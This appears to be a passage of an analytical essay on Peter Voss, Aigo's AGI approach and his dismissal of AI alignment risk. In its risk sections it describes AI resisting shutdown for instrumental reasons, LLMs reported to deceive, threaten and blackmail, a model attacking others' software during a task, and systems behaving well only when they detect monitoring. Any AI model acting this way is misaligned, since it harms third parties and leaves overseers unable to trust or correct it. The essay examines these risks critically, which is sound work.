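Voss attributes the delay to the fact that hardly anyone has seriously tried to build AGI his way. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović argue that only a tiny number of the field's tens of thousands of researchers work directly on AGI. They say academics need publications, companies need impressive demonstrations, and most leading experts trained in statistics, mathematics or logic, not in the study of thinking. Aigo itself had about three dozen staff in early 2024, according to Voss, and 10 or 12 later that year, after he had put the commercial business on hold. In 2026 he was seeking investors for a Series A, typically a start-up's first large round of venture capital.

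He also blames the "Narrow AI Trap", in which pressure for quick results leads developers to rely on their own intelligence instead of the system's. Aigo also fell into this trap. Voss writes that it produced several impressive AGI demonstrations around 2019, then turned to call centers and added many hand-written rules, "with eyes wide open".

According to Voss, 1-800-Flowers used to hire 3,000 temporary workers for two weeks around Valentine's Day, and Aigo automated about 90% of the chat support. But people had to enter business rules and other knowledge by hand, which he says cost several hundred thousand dollars. He also says the commercial technology has brought in more than $100 million in revenue. These are his own figures, and Infosys' *Aigo*, a partner's marketing page, confirms only that Aigo has a product for businesses. If the figures are right, they show that the product was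 useful, but they aren't good evidence for AGI because the system couldn't learn the job by reading the manuals.

Lack of money could well explain why Aigo hasn't finished, but it doesn't explain as well why there is so little evidence for its approach. Voss says that the system trains on one ordinary computer and needs about a million times less data than an LLM. If so, a small team should be able to demonstrate its advantage on a small problem, and a clear win would help it raise money. Voss and Jovanović acknowledge that, after several decades of work, no cognitive architecture has shown enough commercial promise for wide adoption. They blame inefficient, overly modular designs and weak theories of learning. Their own design is supposed to fix those faults, which is another reason to ask for results.

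### What would count against Aigo?

Voss thinks existing benchmarks are the wrong way to look for such results. He and Jovanović argue that an early AGI would do badly on professional exams, high-level IQ tests and specialized tasks because it would know very little. They want tests that fit a system's underlying theory, senses and curriculum, ideally written by an outsider who understands all three. They are right that a test of knowledge is unfair to a system designed to start with little. But a test tailored to Aigo's theory could show only that Aigo meets the theory's requirements, not that meeting them leads to general intelligence.

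Better tests now exist. The ARC-AGI-3 games need little prior knowledge, and a system could do well on the long-term memory part of the framework in *A Definition of AGI* without knowing much else. BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* uses stages of child development to test vision, language, cognition, motion, learning and values. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children and reports that leading AI agents often fail tasks that children find easy. The Wechsler scale starts at age six, slightly above the level Voss claims for Aigo, but his plan should take the system there soon. He already says Aigo checks its progress with "industry-standard cognitive tests", so publishing the scores would be an obvious start.

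His own test for AGI is whether a system can learn and carry out a new task as easily as a person can, and his example is a call-center job. An outside tester could give INSA the manuals for a company it has never dealt with, let it ask a supervisor questions, and correct its mistakes. After a week, the tester could change some of the company's rules and check whether INSA applied the new ones and still followed the rest. A human trainee and an LLM with notes would do the same job, and the tester would record how many hours people spent preparing and helping each one.

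Voss claims only the abilities of a young child for the current system, so failing this test today wouldn't refute the approach, and a simpler job would be fair for now. It would count against him if INSA needed new hand-written rules for each subject, or if adding knowledge made its old answers worse. His case would suffer most if an LLM with notes learned the job as well as INSA and remembered it as long, because even a working Aigo would then have no advantage in the ability he considers most important.

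## His view of AI risk

Voss thinks the main danger in AI is too little intelligence. In April 2023 he told Agiledrop's Agile Digital Transformation Podcast that many present risks come from systems that aren't smart enough. He also called alignment, the task of making an AI's goals fit what people want, a "non-problem". He doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe, but he has called an overnight takeover "impossible" and says he sees "absolutely no evidence" that systems like his would want to kill people.

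### The quarrel over "Friendly AI"

Voss's early opponents were at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, where Eliezer Yudkowsky was working out how to build an AI that would stay benevolent. The institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) explained the reasoning behind a set of guidelines, which recommended that developers build in safety features early. Voss responded to the guidelines in an essay, which the biography *About Peter Voss* lists among his writings.

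Schoon (2003) defended the institute in an email to two AI mailing lists. He argued that an AI that redesigns itself will at some point choose the values of its successor. If it merely obeys a programmer's list, it may follow the list literally and miss its purpose, so it has to understand why its values are good. Yudkowsky thought that people who couldn't ensure this shouldn't try to build a mind. Schoon agreed, and named Voss and Goertzel as holding the opposite view. He suspected that the two sides disagreed about when to work on friendliness because they disagreed about how suddenly danger could arise.

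In 2023, Voss argued that no AGI could quickly become smart enough to outwit everyone's defenses. He said that complex software has far more ways to go wrong than right, and that when it goes wrong it usually just doesn't work.

This is a good reason to doubt an overnight leap, but the institute worried about software that keeps doing things nobody expected. Voss himself expects fast progress after AGI arrives. On The Troubadour Podcast in 2024, he imagined training one AGI as a cancer researcher and making a million copies that would work around the clock and share their findings. Developers could do the same with AI research, which would leave them much less time to correct mistakes.

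### Better thinking, better conduct

Voss (2006), in *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations*, argued that AGI would make people more moral. The article comes from a lecture he gave in December 2005. He assumed that everyone ultimately wants people to live happy lives, and that wars and quarrels happen because people don't think through the consequences. He thought an AGI could "whisper in our ear" before someone did something foolish. He also called honesty and integrity by-products of rationality, and inferred that an AGI would have them.

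Nikola Danaylov interviewed Voss twice in 2014. *Peter Voss on AI* (Danaylov, 2014), subtitled "Having more intelligence will be good for mankind!", covered friendly AI and the motivation of an AGI. A month later, *Peter Voss [Part 2]* (2014) discussed whether and how higher intelligence can make people moral.

Voss set out the argument in more detail in 2023, using the American response to the September 11, 2001 attacks as an example. He blamed bad decisions on three things. People react emotionally, as Americans did when they wanted to hit back at somebody. They have bad information, such as the reports of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. And they aren't very good at logic. He argued that an AI assistant could help with all three, and that better thinking would lead to "more moral decisions".

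The argument works for decisions that people come to regret, and Voss practically defines immoral decisions as things "you would rather not have done". But a successful swindler may regret nothing. Better information and clearer logic would help him choose his victims and avoid the police. Voss saw the problem in 2005, when he asked whether AGIs would be "moral amplifiers" that make bad people worse and good people better. He admitted that he hadn't explored the matter much, but had "a strong sense" that they would make people more moral.

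### Objectivism without Ayn Rand

Voss is largely sympathetic to Objectivism, the novelist Ayn Rand's philosophy, which holds that people should rationally pursue their own long-term interest and respect everyone else's freedom to do the same. A comment under the blog post *Superlative Summary* (2007) quotes an interview in which he said her theory of knowledge had inspired crucial parts of his theory of intelligence. He rejected her view that choices have no prior causes, because it would rule out human-level intelligence in a deterministic machine.

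In the 2024 interview he predicted that an AGI would reach "very much objectivist principles" by reasoning alone. His argument runs as follows:

1. The purpose of ethics is human flourishing.
2. Ethics can be treated as a science, so reason and evidence can establish what flourishing requires.
3. People need individual freedom in order to flourish.
4. An AGI would reason better than people, who find new conclusions uncomfortable.
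5. It would therefore reach these principles, and sooner than people did.

The interviewer challenged the first premise, pointing out that people took thousands of years to accept that everyone's flourishing matters. Voss replied that the importance of human flourishing "is the given". But if the AGI doesn't already care about human flourishing, the rest of the argument gives it no reason to start. It could work out that people need freedom without wanting them to have it, just as a biologist can work out what bacteria need. Voss says an AGI would recognize emotions the way a psychologist recognizes a patient's distress without feeling it. It could recognize moral reasons in the same detached way.

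Rand's theory complicates Voss's view. She based values on a living thing's need to keep itself alive, and argued that an indestructible robot could have no values at all. Voss says AGIs won't want to flourish themselves. If so, an ethics of self-interest gives them nothing to pursue, though it would give them a reason to protect themselves if they did want to flourish.

The general objection is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. How well an AI reasons therefore helps predict how effectively it will pursue its goal, but not whether the goal is good.

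Some philosophers would dispute this. Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, grant other agents rights to freedom and well-being. This would supply the step missing from Voss's argument, but Gewirth's argument is controversial, and an AI could accept it without acting on it. Voss also concedes much of the thesis. In the 2005 lecture, he said AGI was unlikely to harm people "unless it is specifically designed to", and that one built by the military to kill would presumably have a different psychology from one built by his company. If both could be equally intelligent, intelligence doesn't determine their goals.

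He then has to rely on the designers. In a second interview with Agiledrop, a few months after the first, he said systems like his are "designed specifically to help humans", and that people who worry about hostile AI mostly approach the subject as theorists. That may be true of some of them, but the worry is that designers will fail to build a helpful system even if they intend to.

### A mind without evolved drives

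Voss also argues that an AGI would have no reason to turn on people. He said in 2005 that the desires for life, liberty and happiness come from evolution, and that a machine hasn't evolved. In 2024 he said an AGI would need versions of the "cognitive" emotions, such as surprise, to direct its thinking, but not the emotions that serve survival and reproduction, such as jealousy, love and hatred. He sees no reason to build those in.

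This is a good answer to films in which a robot hates its makers, but it doesn't address the argument from instrumental convergence. Most goals give an agent reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown, because resources help it succeed and it can't do anything once it is off. An AI could therefore resist shutdown to finish a task, even if it didn't fear death.

Voss could reply that an AGI would have no motivation of its own and would only serve its users' goals. But he also says that once people have set a goal, such as curing a cancer, the system must work largely autonomously and decide how to reach it. Designers might be able to make it accept shutdown and stay within limits, but that is alignment work, so Voss can't rely on it while claiming that alignment isn't a problem.

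A machine can also pick up human behavior without having evolved. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) discusses reports of deception, threats and blackmail by LLMs, and its subtitle refers to "learned human interaction structures". Aigo could pick up such behavior too, since Voss lists imitation among its ways of learning and told Agiledrop that he would use the knowledge in LLMs to train it.

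### Misuse and the personal assistant

Voss takes the risk of people misusing AGI more seriously than the risk of AGI turning against people. In 2005 he called AGI in the wrong human hands "a much bigger concern" than an evil AGI. He reasoned that a machine with a mind of its own might well be benign, whereas a mere tool would be only as moral as its user, which he found "much more frightening". By 2023 he was less worried about misuse, and said AGI would be "a lot harder to abuse" than narrow AI because it would help people think things through.

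Yet the product he described in 2024, a personal assistant, looks much like the tool that frightened him. The user owns it, and it serves the user's agenda and keeps the user's secrets. If it helps with whatever its owner wants, a criminal can abuse it. But if it refuses some requests, it isn't simply serving the owner's agenda, and someone has to decide what it should refuse and check that it does.

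He also concedes that AGI would cause "massive, massive unemployment". He compares this to everyone winning the lottery, but admits that many people would find the adjustment traumatic. The comparison holds only if people who lose their wages receive a share of the new wealth, which depends on politics as well as technology.

### The cost of waiting

Voss said in 2023 that humanity may need AGI "to save us from ourselves". He discussed the same question in A Beginner's Guide to AI's *Meet the Man Who Coined AGI* (2025), and spoke about how AGI could lead to human flourishing in a 2025 talk for MPCR Lab. He argued against the six-month pause in AI development that an open letter proposed in March 2023, on the grounds that any delay to AGI would also delay its help in curing diseases, cleaning up pollution and supplying energy.

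The cost could be very large, but it has to be weighed against any reduction in risk. Suppose AGI would save B lives a year, a pause lasts d years, and the pause lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills N people by Δp. Counting only lives, the pause is worthwhile if

Δp × N > B × d

The most generous assumption for Voss is that AGI would prevent all of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A six-month pause would then mean 30 million deaths that AGI could have prevented. Since extinction would kill 8 billion people, the pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points.

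Voss's case therefore depends on Δp being close to zero, and he gave reasons for thinking it is. He said safety researchers had made "zero progress" on alignment in 20 years, so another six months wouldn't help. He also argued that nobody could check whether small teams were obeying, and that China would gain time to catch up. These are reasonable objections to that pause, but they are much weaker against a longer one that governments could enforce. If researchers really had made no progress on a problem that might be serious, that would be a reason for more caution.

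### Knowing that an attack is harmful

An LLM's conduct could contradict its moral judgement. Suppose a tester gives an LLM a cybersecurity task, and the model attacks somebody else's software to finish it. When the tester asks about such an attack separately, the model says it would be harmful. Yet it attacks just as often after the tester tells it the target is real.

None of Voss's three causes would explain this well. The model has no evolved emotions to cloud its judgement. It has the relevant information and reaches the right conclusion when asked, but doesn't act on it.

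Voss could answer that an LLM is not AGI. He says LLMs lack metacognition, so he would expect a model to give one verdict when questioned and act on another during a task. In his view, a real AGI would monitor its own thinking and notice the conflict. That is a fair reply, and testers could check it on Aigo once the system can do comparable work. But an AGI that noticed the conflict would still have to put avoiding harm ahead of finishing the task, and Voss hasn't explained why intelligence would guarantee that priority.

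If a later, more capable model attacked less, that would fit Voss's hope that better AI will behave better. But greater intelligence might not be the reason, since developers also change how they train each new model. The model might also have recognized the test and behave worse elsewhere.

### Does it help that LLMs are not AGI?

Even if Voss is right that LLMs can't lead to AGI, it could still arrive soon by his own estimate, because he expects to build it another way within about two years of getting funding. A system can also do harm without meeting his definition of AGI. An LLM that forgets everything after a task can still do damage during it, and today's models can carry out long software tasks. Voss told Agiledrop that current AI is dangerous because of its limits.

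Voss's kind of AGI would in some ways be harder to control than an LLM. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed, so developers can test the same model that people will use. A system that learns in real time could pass its tests and then learn something dangerous from a user. It might also be cheap. Voss talks of replacing a desk worker with a $10,000 machine, and governments would find millions of such machines much harder to monitor than large data centers. In 2005 he expected legal limits on AGI to be "largely ineffective".

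Voss proposes that people learn to trust AGIs as they do employees, by starting them on small jobs, letting them build a reputation and having them check one another. This should catch many ordinary mistakes. It would work less well with a million copies of one AGI, which would share the same faults, or with a system that behaved well only when it detected that it was being monitored.

Aigo's design may have one safety advantage, since its knowledge graph should be easier to inspect than a language model's billions of weights. Aigo could test this now by having outsiders teach the system a harmful rule and then checking whether inspectors who don't know the rule can find it in the graph before the system acts on it.
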